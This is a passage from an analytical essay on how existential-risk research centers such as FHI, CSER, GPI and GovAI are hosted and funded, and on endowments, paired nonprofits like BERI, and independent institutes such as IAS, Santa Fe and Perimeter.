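FHI discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, but the plan went no further. FHI staff suspected that the philosophers sabotaged it, but Ough reports no evidence for this. Physics also had its own reasons for caution. It is used to large grants and technical staff, but few of FHI's researchers were physicists, so it would soon have had the same trouble judging their work.

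Leaving Oxford was the only option that didn't require another part of the university to take FHI in. The AI governance team left in 2021. The rest of the institute hesitated because they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

He is probably right about the timing. In 2019 FHI could have left with a large team and several years of promised funding, some of it not yet paid out. By 2023 it had a few senior researchers and a suspended director. A commenter on Sandberg's report noticed that the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company later listed on Bostrom's website as his affiliation, had registered in August 2023. Somebody was therefore preparing an alternative before the faculty announced its decision, but by then FHI had few people left to move.

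### Sandberg's lessons

In the section of his report called "Where we failed", Sandberg's main lesson is that a center inside a larger organization has to spend time on its relationship with that organization, so that both benefit and know it. He recommends finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders" who can predict how a message will sound to the faculty before anyone sends it.

He also thinks FHI kept its informal habits for too long. It had few planning meetings and little hierarchy, which suited a handful of researchers but left a staff of 40 without clear delegation. In his personal essay, he adds that a growing organization must change its outside relationships as well as its internal structure. While an institute of four can rely on a director who is on good terms with the chair, one of 40 needs written agreements, regular meetings, and someone whose job is to keep the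 host informed.

Sandberg argues that long-term, flexible funding is more valuable than big funding. FHI's experience partly supports him. A three-year award large enough to pay for 56 people encouraged it to expand faster than its host could manage, and £13 million over ten years might have done more good. But flexible funding does not help a center that needs someone else's permission to spend it.

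### The warning signs in order

FHI's staff had foreseen the danger. In 2019 they listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on each other's suggestions. Many entries were versions of "administrative headwinds", and some mentioned a hiring freeze. Someone also warned that too much of FHI's thinking ended up in private documents and had no wider effect. A veteran who described the exercise to Ough thought the same had happened to the list.

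| When | Warning sign | What FHI could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2010s | A manager has to repair relations with the faculty | Make this a permanent part of a senior person's job |
| 2017–2018 | Grants require hiring on a scale the faculty has never handled | Agree on a yearly number of hires with the faculty before accepting the money |
| 2018 | A new chair arrives | Ask what the chair wants changed, and fix the cheap things, such as email and risk assessments, at once |
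| 2019 | Staff predict a hiring freeze | Give one person the task of preventing it, and open talks with other hosts |
| April 2020 | Covid rules restrict administrative hiring | Apply for approval of the most important posts, using the external funding as grounds |
| Late 2020 | FHI loses the freedom to hire and raise funds | Ask for written reasons and conditions for lifting the freeze, and set a date for leaving if nothing changes |
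| August 2021 | A senior researcher resigns over management | Appoint a chief executive or co-director from the existing staff |
| June 2022 | The headcount is back at its 2017 level | Move the remaining team while it still has several active projects |

The list is much clearer in hindsight. In 2019, FHI's meetings were standing room only, its work was attracting attention from governments, and many of the staff would have found a proposal to leave Oxford absurd. A center is unlikely to decide calmly whether to leave once a dispute has started, so it should choose a trigger in advance. Six months without permission to hire would be reasonable. At FHI's rate of turnover, a center of 40 would have lost about six people by then and would still have enough staff to be worth moving.

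## Renewing a center on fixed-term money at CSER and GPI

FHI had money it couldn't spend. At most centers, the problem is that money runs out on a date known in advance. A three-year grant pays for a researcher's three-year contract, and when both end, the center must find another grant or lose the researcher.

A permanent post would solve this, but it is a far bigger commitment for the university. Someone who costs £75,000 a year, including pension and taxes, costs £225,000 over three years and £2.25 million over a thirty-year career. Before agreeing, a finance officer will want to see income that should last as long as the post. That income could come from the university's regular budget, teaching fees, or an endowment, which is a donation the university invests so that it can spend a small share every year.

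Even a department with regular income may be cautious about creating permanent posts. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of certain Professorships* (2015) recommended a new professorship of astronomy for "a single tenure", so the post would lapse when its first holder left. The School of the Physical Sciences was to pay the full cost from its recurring share of central university funds.

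A permanent post is also less secure in Britain than tenure is in the United States. Since 1988 British universities have been able to make academics redundant when they cut back the work those academics do. *Today it may be UIS, tomorrow you …* (2026), by the 21 Group, a campaign group critical of Cambridge's management, notes that Oxford and Cambridge are unusual in giving their academics a formal say in redundancies.

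### CSER's directors

CSER dates from 2012, but in 2023 it still needed a donor to pay for a director. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *University of Cambridge* (2023), lists a grant of $1 million. According to the record, the institute's support funds the director's post for five years, and CSER could not have recruited a director without it.

Matthew Connelly started in July 2023. By the end of October 2024 he was leaving, and CSER was advertising for his successor. The post had five years of funding, but he held it for little more than a year. A donor who funds a post can't stop its holder from leaving for a better one, and an end date gives the holder a reason to keep looking for other jobs.

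The successor's post was for one year, and it is unclear what happened to the rest of the five years' money. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described the year as time to develop the case for a permanent post, "conditional on the success" of its new master's degree. The director was also expected to help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". The job was due to start in January 2025 and the first students in October, so the year would have ended before any of them graduated.

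S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war and AI, became director in March 2025. She has tenure at the University of Helsinki, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, so a one-year post was less of a risk for her than for most candidates. The University of Cambridge still called her CSER's new director in May 2026, so her appointment has outlasted the advertised year, though that doesn't make it permanent. Short contracts also continue in more junior posts. In 2025 Bright Network, a careers site, advertised for a research assistant to work with her three days a week, initially for 12 months.

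### What the master's degree brings and costs

The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience is a one-year taught master's degree. CSER planned its first intake for October 2025 and is now taking applications for October 2027. The University of Cambridge's job advertisement *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* offered two posts to lead the course, initially funded for four years. In 2026 the university also advertised for a teaching associate, funded for three years from November.

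None of these posts is permanent, but four years is long enough to build a case for renewing them. If the two assistant professors started in 2025, the university will have had about four intakes of students before their funding ends.

Teaching takes time from research, and the course's published structure gives a rough idea of how much. The University of Cambridge promises each student 10 hours of individual supervision. There are also 24 hours of core classes, an 8-hour module on methods for studying the future, and electives of 6 hours each. Suppose CSER has 20 students and offers eight electives:

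- **Supervision:** 20 × 10 = 200 hours
- **Classes:** 24 + 8 + (8 × 6) = 80 hours
- **Total:** 280 hours

Divided between three people, that is about 93 hours each. If every hour with students requires another three hours of preparation, marking and email, each person spends 373 hours, a little under a quarter of a working year. There is a lot of marking, since 20 students hand in up to 490,000 words in total. The first year probably takes much longer, because someone has to design the course.

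This teaching takes time from people who might otherwise do research full-time, as FHI's staff did, but the load is modest for an academic job. Classes take the same time however many students attend, so doubling the intake to 40 would double the fees but raise contact time only from 280 hours to 480.

The effect on what people study is harder to judge. Electives change every year to reflect the staff's current research, so researchers can often teach the subject they are working on. Teaching probably has more influence on whom the center hires. The course covers AI, nuclear risks, pandemics and disasters, and CSER needs someone who can teach each of them. One assistant professor, Charlotte Hammer, has a job title that specifies health security, according to CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. A philosopher who wants to spend five years on the moral status of digital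 minds may be harder to fit in.

A syllabus can also protect subjects that donors neglect. If students will pay to learn about disasters as well as AI, CSER has a reason to keep its volcano researchers even when donors aren't interested in their work.

### GPI's grants and closure

GPI had a more generous donor. Open Philanthropy recommended about $17.6 million for it in six rounds between 2018 and 2023. The dates and amounts come from Open Philanthropy and from *Global Priorities Institute*, the grant record of Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

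| Date | Amount | Period, where given | Paid through | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2018 | $3.1m | Five years | Americans for Oxford, a charity that raises money for the university | General support, including early-career researchers |
| April 2020 | $3.3m | | Oxford | General support, especially early-career research fellows |
| June 2021 | $3.3m | Four years | Oxford | General support |
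| August 2022 | $2.3m | Two years | | General support |
| February 2023 | $2.5m | | Effective Ventures | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | $3.1m | | Effective Ventures and Oxford | Operating costs |

The money went largely to fixed-term posts. Good Ventures describes the 2020 grant as paying for "early-career, non-tenured research fellows" in philosophy or economics. Funding such posts is a sensible way to find talented people and produce papers, but it doesn't give a university permanent staff in the subject.

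GPI's record in philosophy journals was excellent, and its economics publications include one paper in *Econometrica* and two in the *American Economic Review*, both among the most prestigious journals in the field. But all three papers were by research affiliates rather than GPI's own staff. An affiliate who has a job elsewhere can continue the same research after a center closes, which is a strong argument for having affiliates at a center that may not last.

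GPI's second director, the economist Eva Vivalt, also had a permanent post elsewhere, and took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute. She wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she would return to Toronto in the fall to teach. Connelly, Vivalt and Amadae all came from professorships abroad. Candidates like these can risk taking a fixed-term post, but they also have somewhere to go when a center's prospects worsen.

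The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason, and expresses hope that other researchers will continue the institute's work. The four-year grant from June 2021 would have ended a few weeks earlier. But Open Philanthropy's account of the grant doesn't link it to the closure, and GPI had received two more rounds of money in 2023.

FHI's history is a poor guide to GPI's. The two institutes were in the same faculty, but GPI went on recruiting after FHI's freeze began. GPI could have closed because of money, a decision by Oxford, a choice by its own leaders, or something else. Its closure doesn't prove that Oxford rejects research on the far future, or that good papers can't keep a center open.

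Universities sometimes do explain such decisions. University College London cited financial sustainability when it announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, another interdisciplinary center, in July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026).

### The Uehiro institute and the case for endowments

The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese nonprofit, has supported the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's neighbor for years, since 2003. In October 2024 a new gift from the foundation turned the centre into the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which is in the Humanities Division rather than the Faculty of Philosophy. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024) lists senior appointments, postdoctoral fellowships and scholarships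 among the gift's uses. It doesn't state the amount or call the gift an endowment, so some of the money may be for a limited period.

The institute's first change of director looks much easier than CSER's. Roger Crisp finished his term in autumn 2026, and Thomas Douglas became interim director on 1 October while the search for a permanent one continued, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. Both were already Oxford professors, and Crisp stayed on as a senior research fellow. The institute didn't first have to find a donor to fund the post or persuade someone to move countries.

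Some gifts to other parts of Oxford are clearly endowments. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation has endowed professorships at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the University of Oxford. The Uehiro Foundation has endowed a fund at St Anne's College, though for graduate students rather than researchers.

An endowment funds much less research now than spending the same money over a few years. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million would provide $200,000 a year for five years, but only $40,000 a year as an endowment that pays out 4%. At that rate, endowing the $17.6 million for GPI would have provided about $700,000 a year indefinitely. GPI would still exist, but with less than a third of the annual budget those grants gave it.

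Many donors to this field would choose not to endow posts. Someone who thinks advanced AI may determine humanity's future within ten years has little reason to pay for a professor in 2060. GPI's researchers examined this kind of choice. MacAskill questioned whether the present is an unusually influential time in a paper on the "hinge of history", and Philip Trammell wrote a report on when philanthropists should invest their money and give it later. A donor who is unsure could endow one or two posts and spend the rest now.

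### Cambridge's medical research units

A center can also lose money that its host had come to regard as permanent. The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder, used to give its research units core funding and review each of them about every five years. It has replaced this with a competition for Centres of Research Excellence, which can receive money for up to 14 years. Existential-risk researchers would welcome funding for that long, but the old units have no guarantee of winning it. By January 2025, according to the university staff union UCU (2025), all three units that had applied had failed, and a unit in Glasgow was due to close.

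Cambridge had six MRC units with about 550 staff. The 21 Group's *Cambridge University and the MRC Units* (2026) reports that the university quickly announced it could not absorb them all at once. The epidemiology unit was the first to move, and became part of a university institute in April 2026. The group quotes Cambridge's Board of Scrutiny, an internal watchdog, which counted 29 redundancies as well as other departures. The board had also received information suggesting that the business case was weak and that staff got important documents late.

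Neuroscientists at Cambridge are now losing their jobs too. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* reported on 2 December 2026 that the leaders of three internationally renowned programs were leaving. Scientists being made redundant accused the university of mishandling the process.

According to Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, some MRC units had histories of more than a century, and 608 people signed an open letter asking the government to save them. No existential-risk center has a comparable record or as many defenders. A small center would be much cheaper to rescue than six medical units, but its director shouldn't assume that Cambridge will step in because the research is good. An endowment protects a center better, because the university already has the money and a funder can't redirect it to a new program.

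One of the MRC's older policies is worth copying. When a unit moved into a university, MRC (2022) promised to pay core staff's contractual redundancy costs for six years if the job losses resulted from an MRC review or a new director's plans. A large donor could make a similar promise to a center's host. It would cost nothing if the center succeeded, and it would make open-ended contracts less risky for the university.

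### A budget for five permanent posts

Suppose a center wants a permanent director and four permanent researchers who also teach. If the director costs £120,000 a year and each researcher costs £75,000, including pension and taxes, the five posts cost £420,000 a year, excluding offices and administrators.

An endowment has to be large enough for its annual payout to cover that cost:

Endowment = annual cost ÷ payout rate = £420,000 ÷ 0.04 = £10.5 million

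The center would need an endowment of £14 million at a 3% payout rate but only £8.4 million at 5%, though a higher payout makes it more likely that inflation or bad investments will erode the fund. An administrator who costs £60,000 a year would add £1.5 million to the endowment needed at 4%. The University of Oxford also takes a one-time charge from all gifts made after 1 August 2024. The charge is currently 2.5% on at least some gifts, and at that rate the center would need about £10.8 million instead of £10.5 million.

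Past gifts suggest that these figures are realistic but not generous. The Sekyra Foundation gave £2.8 million to secure Oxford's main chair in moral philosophy, according to Cherwell. At 4% that provides £112,000 a year, close to the assumed cost of the director. The Saïd family gave £3.3 million for a vaccine professorship and the university contributed £1.66 million, according to UK Fundraising's *Oxford’s vaccine research & development receives £3.3 million donation from Saïd family* (2020). New College and its partner hoped to raise £30 million for a whole institute on charity, according to UK Fundraising's *Oxford University to host Institute of Charity* (2019).

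The alternative is to recruit enough students. The fees for two other Cambridge courses give a plausible range. The University of Cambridge's *Course Fees* lists £45,144 for a full-time master's at its Bennett School, and its *Fees and Funding* lists £22,638 for home students and £39,900 for overseas students on a two-year master's in international relations. The university, and often a college, would take part of each fee. The table shows how many new students the center would need every year to cover £420,000.

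| Total fee per student | If the center gets half | If the center gets a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £45,144 | 19 | 38 |
| £39,900 | 22 | 43 |
| £22,638 | 38 | 75 |

The share of the fee that reaches the center matters as much as the fee itself, and a director should negotiate it before designing a course. If a center covers its students' fees with scholarships from its own grants, the students bring in no new money.

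Fee income is also less steady than an endowment. If a center gets half of each student's £45,144 fee and expects 19 students but enrolls only 12, it receives £158,000 less than it planned, which is about the cost of two researchers. Reserves can cover one bad year, but a university won't want to rely on fee income after only one good year.

I would combine the two sources. A £3 million endowment would cover the director, and fees from 14 students at the highest rate, with half going to the center, would cover the other four posts. A poor year of recruitment would then not threaten the director's job, and the donor would need to give less than a third of the £10.5 million.

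The center should also agree with its host on what would make the posts permanent. CSER's advertisement made the director's post conditional on the "success" of the master's degree, which is vague. A better test would be enrolling 14 fee-paying students in each of the first three years. If the course began in October 2025, the university would know by October 2027 whether it had met this target, while staff on four-year contracts still had well over a year left.

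## Combining a university center with an outside nonprofit

A center can stay at its university without always working at the university's pace. It can work with a paired nonprofit, share a building with charities, or let one team spin out while the rest stay. A founder can also set up an affiliated institute from the start. All these arrangements involve two employers, and disputes are most likely over work that each thinks is the other's responsibility.

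| Arrangement | Who is legally responsible | Where this gets unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired nonprofit | Each body for its own staff, money and contracts | A charity's employee works in a university lab under a professor |
| Shared premises | The leaseholder for the building, and each employer for its own staff | One body's staff use another's facilities |
| Spin-out | The new organization, for the contracts it signs or takes over | Someone works for it while keeping a university job |
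| Affiliated institute | The institute, except where the university agrees to take responsibility | A professor with two employers invents something or faces a complaint |

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is the main nonprofit in this field that works alongside university centers. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017, and its first client was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The center's first conference took place outside normal working hours, and university staff weren't available at short notice, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent the center a web developer, so a student no longer had to maintain the website. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI because universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative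 help.

Under the original procedure, described in a grant proposal by BERI (2017), a research group asked for help with a specific task. BERI's executive director judged how much the task mattered and whether anyone else could do it. BERI then tried out a contractor, typically for two months, before offering a bigger project. By 2023 BERI was inviting university groups and individual academics to apply for a trial collaboration, and offering free services to those it accepted.

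Those services include buying equipment and software, paying contractors abroad, and using suppliers that the university doesn't support. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty* gives the example of hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. BERI also hires people for longer. Most of its employees work inside the research groups it supports, and it can pay them more than a university pay scale might allow. In 2023, two of its machine learning engineers received about $151,000 and $182,000 in pay and benefits.

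BERI has grown quickly. It had 14 university collaborations at the start of 2022 and 37 two years later, when it had a core staff of two (BERI 2024). In April 2026 it reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants for 2025. It was also hiring a deputy director who could eventually run the organization, a job it said would be "five or six roles" elsewhere. The job description allots about 35% of the deputy's time to supporting collaborations directly, which in a 40-hour week is about seven minutes per collaboration. Other staff share the work, and many groups will need nothing in a given week, but a charity with this much demand could become as slow as the university offices it was meant to bypass.

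Running BERI costs little. It spent $6.95 million in 2023, according to Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which presents BERI's tax filings. More than half of this went to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, so the total overstates what university groups received. Excluding some grant money that BERI returned, about 5% of the spending went to management. A university's overhead rate is much higher, but it also pays for buildings and libraries.

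Donors pay for the free services, and their support varies. In 2024 BERI spent $7.57 million but took in $5.76 million. It could draw on earlier grants, but at the end of 2023 only $0.7 million of its $6.1 million in net assets had no donor restrictions. A center that relies on BERI should know how it would pay its research assistants if BERI couldn't.

The best evidence that BERI helps is a January 2022 survey of its collaborators. BERI asked 58 people and got 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents thought that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their effort. These figures may be too high, because people tend to be kind about a free service and satisfied collaborators may have been more likely to reply. Even if the true figures are half as large, BERI made a real difference. One respondent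 complained of losing BERI's support after leaving the organization it had been helping.

### Rules that limit a paired nonprofit

The first limit is on payments to insiders. BERI's founder has also been a research scientist at the first center BERI served. This is legal, but US tax law penalizes a charity's insiders if they receive more than their work is worth. The tax is 25% of the excess, and rises to 200% if they don't correct it. BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy, and two of its three voting board members in 2023 were independent. A center's director shouldn't vote on the charity's spending for that center.

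Universities have their own rules for staff who take outside money. Brown University bans employees from being paid twice for the same work unless a supervisor approves. The University of Oregon's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells staff to disclose outside income that comes from their university duties, and any plan to supervise their own students outside the university. At Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that the University of California manages, *Outside Employment and Consulting* (2023) requires advance approval for outside work related to an employee's job. A center therefore can't safely use a charity to top up a postdoc's salary. The charity should pay different people or fund clearly different work.

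Employment law also restricts who can be a contractor. Under California's AB 5 law, a worker normally counts as a contractor only if the hirer doesn't control how they work, the work is outside the hirer's usual business, and the worker has an established trade of their own. Some professions are exempt. A freelance illustrator who draws two diagrams would probably qualify as a contractor, but a research assistant who works full-time for a year under a professor's direction probably wouldn't. If the charity had treated the assistant as a contractor, it could owe back taxes and benefits. In the UK, someone in that position may count as an agency worker, who after 12 weeks has a right to the same basic pay as a direct recruit.

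Contractors normally own the copyright in what they produce unless they sign it over. A center that wants to publish a contractor's code should check that the contract assigns the rights to someone who will let the center publish it.

The simplest way to avoid confusion is to give each organization its own part of a project. In 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 for BERI's work on managing risks from AI, and a separate grant for related work at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a Berkeley research center. Each organization could then hire under its own rules.

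Universities may be less happy about grants that go to an outside nonprofit instead of to them. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records a $17,000 grant in 2021 for FHI's governance team, paid to the charity BERI. FHI was under a fundraising freeze at the time. GPI later received some of its grants through Effective Ventures. A faculty could see such payments as less work for its finance office or as a way around its decisions. It will probably take the first view if the center asked beforehand.

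### Trajan House

In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, on the outskirts of Oxford, where its neighbors were GPI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. Everyone kept the same employer, and university staff were still barred from a nap room that their neighbors could use. Ough doesn't explain the ban, but the university may not have wanted to be responsible for accidents in a room it didn't run.

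Sharing a building mainly made it easier for people with different employers to talk. A university researcher could discuss a draft with someone at a charity over lunch, without a contract or a visitor's pass. It also made the departure of FHI's governance team less disruptive, because the team left Oxford University but stayed in the building.

The main drawback was that outsiders found it harder to tell the organizations apart. In the summer of 2022, it seemed to Ough's sources that every other person at Trajan House was traveling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations. FHI staff were among the travelers. When Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that autumn, Oxford had a reason to worry about a building where its employees worked.

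Ough suggests that moving into a building with effective altruism groups may not have helped FHI's relations with Oxford. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought the university had a "weird beef" with the movement, driven by personal grudges. But the move can't have caused FHI's hiring freeze, which had already begun, and GPI kept recruiting from the same building. The move may have done more harm by reducing FHI's contact with its university colleagues just when it needed allies. After FHI closed, university staff forbade the other tenants to use its empty room.

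A center that shares office space with charities should keep a few desks in its host's department and have senior staff use them every week. Separate signs, email addresses and event invitations help journalists and university officers see who employs whom.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a program at FHI in 2017, became a center in 2018, and left in 2021. Sandberg attributes the departure to the faculty's restrictions, but GovAI said at the time that it left because its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told the team that he couldn't hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his appointment. The team had already considered becoming a nonprofit because overhead would be much lower, and most of its members already worked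 outside Oxford. Both accounts can be true, since a team that was happy with its faculty might have looked for a new director and stayed.

Oxford had some reason to refuse. A forum commenter immediately asked how an organization co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of companies like Google. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, government or academia. By the relaunch, Ben Garfinkel led GovAI as acting director and Dafoe was its president. GovAI also said that it did not currently take money from private companies. But its five advisers included Dafoe and two members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. GovAI had to write its own conflict-of-interest rules outside the university and persuade people to trust them.

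Some things move easily from a British university to a new organization, and others don't:

- **Staff contracts.** When a whole team moves as a unit, UK law may transfer its contracts automatically, with the same pay and end dates but without most pension rights. GovAI's split was less tidy. Five people from FHI expected to be involved "pending university approval", and Garfinkel was still an FHI research fellow when he became acting director.
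- **Unspent grants.** These stay with the university unless it and the funder agree to move them. GovAI was raising money as it left, so it probably couldn't count on much from FHI's large 2018 award, which had partly been for its work.
- **Intellectual property.** A team that mainly writes papers can take its work along, but one with valuable software or data would have to negotiate.
- **Name.** GovAI kept its name, which didn't include the word "Oxford".
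- **Visas.** A sponsored worker needs a new employer with its own licence. Getting one often takes up to eight weeks, so the new organization should apply before anyone resigns.
- **Students.** They stay enrolled at the university and need a supervisor there. GovAI could offer three-month fellowships instead, but not degrees.

A new organization may also need another organization to handle its money until its own accounts and legal status are ready. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave GovAI temporary fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity receives and spends money for a project and takes legal responsibility for it.

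### What GovAI lost by leaving

GovAI relaunched with ten people, including Dafoe, and 18 outside affiliates. It was advertising for a chief of staff and research fellows while FHI, in the same building, couldn't hire freely. This is about as close as the field has come to an experiment on hosting, because the two groups shared a history, a research area and a major funder, but only the one outside the university could grow. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

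GovAI's research didn't obviously suffer. It lists publications in *Science*, in the political science journal *International Organization* and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, though some of its output dates from the Oxford years. In 2023 its researchers led *Frontier AI Regulation*, a widely read proposal for safety standards and government oversight of the most capable models, with co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies.

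GovAI also kept its access to policymakers after leaving the university. In 2024 the European Commission chose academics and other experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Markus Anderljung of GovAI became a vice-chair of one working group, and Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative a vice-chair of another, so the Commission evidently didn't require a university post. One set of appointments is weak evidence, but it is hard to find an opportunity that GovAI lost by leaving.

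GovAI's people didn't lose their ties to Oxford when it left, either. Robert Trager, who led a team at GovAI when it relaunched, now co-directs the Oxford Martin initiative.

A skeptic could reply that GovAI had already benefited from Oxford's prestige by the time it left. It had four years of work, a known director and funders who trusted it, and its field was about to become fashionable. A new group of unknown researchers couldn't expect the same results. GovAI's experience is better evidence for starting inside a university and leaving once the team has a reputation than for never joining one.

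### Affiliated institutes

Biomedical research has better-developed examples of institutes that are independent but work closely with universities. The Broad Institute, which studies the genetics of disease, opened in 2004 as a joint project of MIT, Harvard and Harvard's teaching hospitals. MIT administered it at first. After the philanthropists Eli and Edythe Broad gave it a $400 million endowment, it became a separate nonprofit in 2009, with its own staff and board.

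The Arc Institute in Palo Alto was independent from its launch in 2021, with $650 million from technology donors. It works with Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. For a group leader, the arrangement works roughly like this:

1. Arc hires the scientist for a renewable eight-year term and pays for the lab.
2. A department at a partner university decides whether to give the scientist a faculty appointment.
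3. The appointment lets the scientist supervise doctoral students, who enroll at the university and do their research at Arc.
4. The university awards the degree and remains responsible for the student's academic progress.

The department can still refuse someone a university title, but it can't stop the institute from employing them. If FHI had been set up this way, the institute could have employed a virologist even if a philosophy panel had denied them a professorship.

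Intellectual property is harder to separate. Feng Zhang, who developed an important use of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, works at both the Broad Institute and MIT, and the two institutions jointly own some of the resulting patents. An existential-risk institute will rarely have patents worth disputing, but it could be similarly hard to settle who owns a valuable dataset or a tool for testing AI models.

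Money is a bigger obstacle to copying Arc. Its launch funding was nearly forty times FHI's record award, and universities will negotiate for that much money. A small institute has less to offer. It might begin with one professor who spends a day a week at the institute and supervises two or three students, and it should be able to keep running if the professor leaves.

### Terms to agree before founding

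FHI was already short of staff and goodwill when it considered moving elsewhere. A founder has far more bargaining power before the university has announced the center and received the first gift. The table lists terms for a center that starts inside a university and might later leave.

| Subject | What to ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Right to leave | The center's board or director can give six months' notice without proving that the host did anything wrong |
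| Unspent money | The host transfers the balance to a charity with the same purpose within 90 days, after paying existing commitments |
| Staff | Anyone may move, and the host honors the contracts of those who stay |
| Outside work | Named staff can help set up the new organization during the notice period |
| Research | The center can keep using its papers, data, software and mailing lists |
| Name and website | The center keeps its own name and domain but drops the university's, and old web addresses redirect for two years |
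| Students | The university finds supervisors for them, and departing staff can continue as co-supervisors |
| Equipment | The new organization can buy or take whatever the center's grants paid for |
| Disputes | An outside mediator starts work within 30 days, and neither side freezes hiring or spending in the meantime |

A university will probably resist the last of these, because it can't promise to keep spending if it suspects fraud. An exception for suspected misconduct is reasonable if the university must state its grounds in writing.

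The clause on unspent money is the most valuable. Suppose a center has £2 million left when it gives notice. It owes £500,000 to staff who are staying and £100,000 in other bills, so the new organization should receive £1.4 million. If its team costs £70,000 a month, that pays for 20 months. Without the clause, the team would have to raise money for salaries while the university and the donors negotiated over the balance.

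The donor has to agree to this too. If the gift agreement provides the money only for research at the university, the university may have no legal power to send it elsewhere, even when everyone wants it to. The agreement should name the research as the purpose and allow the university to pass the money to another charity that will continue the research.

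## Setting up an independent institute for speculative research

GovAI left Oxford after the university had helped it build a reputation. A founder can also start an institute without a host university, and the argument for doing so is much older than existential-risk research.

### Flexner and the Institute for Advanced Study

Abraham Flexner, an American education reformer, thought that most great discoveries came from people following their curiosity, and that no administrator could have directed them. *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939) gives radio as an example. Guglielmo Marconi got the credit, but Flexner thought he had added only the last technical detail to the work of James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had no practical aim. Flexner conceded that free researchers would waste money and that some would be "harmless cranks", but he thought the discoveries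 were worth far more than the waste.

Flexner's examples support giving researchers freedom better than they support independence from universities. Hertz worked in a university laboratory, and so did Paul Ehrlich, whose aimless experiments with dyes as a student became important to medicine. Michael Faraday, who spent 54 years at the Royal Institution in London, is the clearest example of someone who did all his work outside a university. Flexner also chose projects that had turned out well. His advice to leave researchers alone only partly suits existential-risk researchers, because they have a practical aim. A center that hires someone to study engineered pathogens will object if they switch to an unrelated field.

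Flexner had already put his ideas into practice at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline gave $5 million to found it in 1930, according to its *Mission & History*. That is close to $100 million in today's money, and income from an endowment still pays for much of the work. The institute has permanent professors and a larger group of visiting members. When a Harvard professor asked what his duties would be, Flexner replied that he had none, "only opportunities". In Flexner's day each of the institute's three schools chose its own members, and there were no faculty meetings or committees.

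The institute still depended on a university. Flexner favored the town of Princeton because its university had a good graduate school to work with. Six years after research began, the institute had no building of its own, and its mathematicians were guests in the university's mathematics building.

Of the 64 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, 46 have been faculty or members of the institute. This doesn't show how much independence helped them, because the institute picks people who are already exceptional.

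### Santa Fe and Perimeter

The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico opened in 1984 to do theoretical research across disciplines. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, one of its founders, said they hadn't wanted to be near Harvard or Stanford because of the "enormous pressure of received ideas" there (Gell-Mann, on the website Edge). The location was presumably also convenient, since most of the founders worked at the nearby Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

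Most of the Santa Fe Institute's senior people are external professors employed elsewhere. In 2012 it had more than 100 of them, based at 75 institutions in 16 countries (Santa Fe Institute, 2013). Their universities pay their salaries and have already judged their work, so the institute can bring in economists, biologists and physicists cheaply. It ran on just over $10 million in 2014. It had more than 300 donors and got over 65% of its money from private sources, but that didn't fully protect it. Grant reported in *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* that the institute's director began cutting back during the 2008 financial crisis because he expected donations to fall.

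The Perimeter Institute in Waterloo, Ontario, added government grants to its founder's donations. Mike Lazaridis, who founded the company behind the BlackBerry phone, started the institute in 2000 with $100 million for theoretical physics, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Mix of Private and Public Funds That Built a Physics Powerhouse*. The institute lists grants from the governments of Canada and Ontario that total more than C$420 million between 2002 and 2022, well over twice the roughly C$150 million it lists from Lazaridis. In March 2025 it held C$469 million in investments (Perimeter Institute, 2025). At a 4% payout, these would provide about C$19 million a year even if every other funder left.

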